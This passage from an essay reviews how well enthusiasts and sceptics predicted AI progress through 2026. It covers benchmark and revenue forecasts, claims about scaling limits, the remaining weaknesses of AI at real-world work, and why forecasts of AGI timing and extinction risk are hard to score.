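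A larger group of enthusiasts had more mixed results. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by the research group Epoch AI reports on 421 people, half of whom expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for the FrontierMath test, too high for one programming test and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. The forecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. But they expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did.

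### Scoring the sceptics

The sceptics' record varies greatly from claim to claim, but their predictions about particular limits on reasoning have done badly. LeCun said in a January 2022 interview that even a vastly larger language model would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Later models answer such questions easily. Marcus's example of the trophies and the Apple researchers' puzzles concerned harder kinds of reasoning, but neither gave readers reason to expect what AI would achieve in mathematics by 2026. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By November 2026 AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

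The prediction that progress was about to stall has also been wrong so far. Its best-known slogan is the title of Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Progress has instead accelerated: the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. A hundredfold increase takes almost four years at the earlier rate and about two at the newer one.

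Marcus's claim that scaling alone would not produce AGI is much harder to score, because the companies didn't rely on scaling alone. Todd lists training on ever more data as only one of four sources of progress. The others are reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, extra computing time while it answers, and software that lets it act as an agent. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in abilities. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

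Marcus can fairly say that the companies added these methods because making models bigger wasn't enough. Some of the mathematical successes also used the kind of hybrid he recommends, because programs that check proofs step by step are symbolic. Supporters of scaling can reply that neural networks found the proofs, and that the newer methods also improve with more computing power. The 76 per cent of AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling current approaches would lead to AGI may still prove right. But anyone who inferred from those doubts that progress would be slow was wrong, because researchers quickly found new methods.

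LeCun's broader claim, that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, is still unresolved. An AGI built mainly on a language model would disprove it. The claim would be hard to confirm, because nobody can show that a method will never work. But if another kind of system overtook language models, that would be good evidence for it.

Some popular predictions of failure were about business. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the record of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft didn't know how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22 per cent in 2025, and Google's parent company grew by 15 per cent. These errors don't count against LeCun or Bender, who made different claims. In 2022, Luu had also reviewed predictions by futurists,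 including the enthusiast Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong.

Sceptics have done better on the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI may transform society as electricity and the internet did, without behaving like a separate, superintelligent species. In October 2026 Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment yet, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but become useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. However, AI companies' revenue grew faster than either side expected.

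### The best ground left to sceptics

AI still does much worse at work that no computer can mark. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's jobs. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

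A program can check whether a proof is valid thousands of times while a model is learning, but there is no such test for a research report. That gives sceptics a reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to everything else. But the gap could close, as others have, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch's test was also small, and its graders were judging work against their own house standard.

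Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) found a similar divide among ten predictions made in January. The author had given five easier tasks an 80 per cent chance each of being done by the end of the year, and five harder ones 20 per cent, which implied that about five would be done. By mid-August AI had clearly done two, finishing a Pokémon game and getting a perfect score at the 2026 Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple commercial-quality game. It had also found publishable mathematical results, but it was unclear whether it could explain them well enough for a paper in a top journal. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, which requires weeks of dealing with caterers, photographers and relatives. The author thought milestones overall were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than expected.

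In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) considers what a sceptic can still reasonably believe. He describes a "superintelligence perspective", the view that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people at nearly everything, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams's responsible sceptic doubts this view but admits how fast AI is improving. She doesn't call current systems fancy autocomplete or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy.

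Williams is broadly sympathetic to this scepticism. One of its general arguments is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs unusually strong evidence. But a sceptic's estimate can rise quickly as evidence comes in. Suppose a sceptic gives the superintelligence perspective a 2 per cent chance, and thinks the mathematical results of 2026 were five times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Her estimate should rise to about 9 per cent. She can still think it is probably false, but a 9 per cent chance of such an upheaval is too large for a government to ignore.

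Williams makes much the same point about policy. He knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective, so he thinks sceptics must allow that it may be true. He also thinks the best objections concern speed and scale. They might show that AI will improve itself more slowly, or that its abilities will stay more uneven, but they don't show that AI enthusiasts are wrong about where it is heading. This concession matters less to someone who has to choose a date, because a government that needs new laws in two years would act very differently if it had twenty.

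### Why a good record doesn't settle the date of AGI

In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were about as accurate about the next year as those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree less about future benchmark scores than about what the scores mean. Epoch AI notes that the machine learning tasks in one benchmark are much tidier than real research, with quick feedback and few tasks to handle at once.

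Fisher and Severini (2025) go further in *Making AI Inevitable* and argue that the disagreement is mostly about the history of technology. One person thinks AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and another thinks no earlier invention is a good guide. Their argument is a little overstated, since a technical result such as an AI that could run a laboratory without help should change both people's forecasts. But the two people could agree on every score in Todd's article and still predict dates for AGI that are thirty years apart.

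The passing years settle the matter very slowly as well. Suppose that in 2023 one researcher had a median date of 2032 and another had 2047, and that each thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in any year if it hadn't already. If their medians are m₁ and m₂ years away, then t years without AGI favour the later forecast by a ratio of

2^(t/m₁ − t/m₂)

Between forecasts with medians of 9 and 24 years, three years without AGI favour the later one by only about 1.2 to 1. The ratio would take almost 48 years without AGI to reach 10 to 1. If AGI arrived after exactly three years, that would favour the earlier forecast by only 2.3 to 1. Forecasts that concentrate probability around a particular date are easier to test, which is one reason to ask researchers for more than a median.

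Scoring forecasts of AGI also requires people to agree on whether it has arrived, and the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia already say it has. The 2022 tournament avoided a definition by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent. If he does affirm it, that would count against the superforecasters, but the result would depend on his judgement alone.

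### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to record that they were right. Survival doesn't refute them either, unless the forecaster said that extinction was certain, since someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent still expects to survive.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. If the century passes without such a catastrophe, the sceptics will have given that outcome a 99.88 per cent chance and the worried group an 80 per cent chance, so the evidence would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally credible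 should then be only 56 per cent confident in the sceptics.

We also can't decide whom to believe by looking at who did well on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. The superforecasters did poorly on the Olympiad and the specialists did better, but that is little reason to prefer the specialists' high estimates of extinction risk to the superforecasters' low ones. The 22 participants instead looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds about the risk. Whether those events happen can test some of the reasoning behind a forecast, but not the final number.
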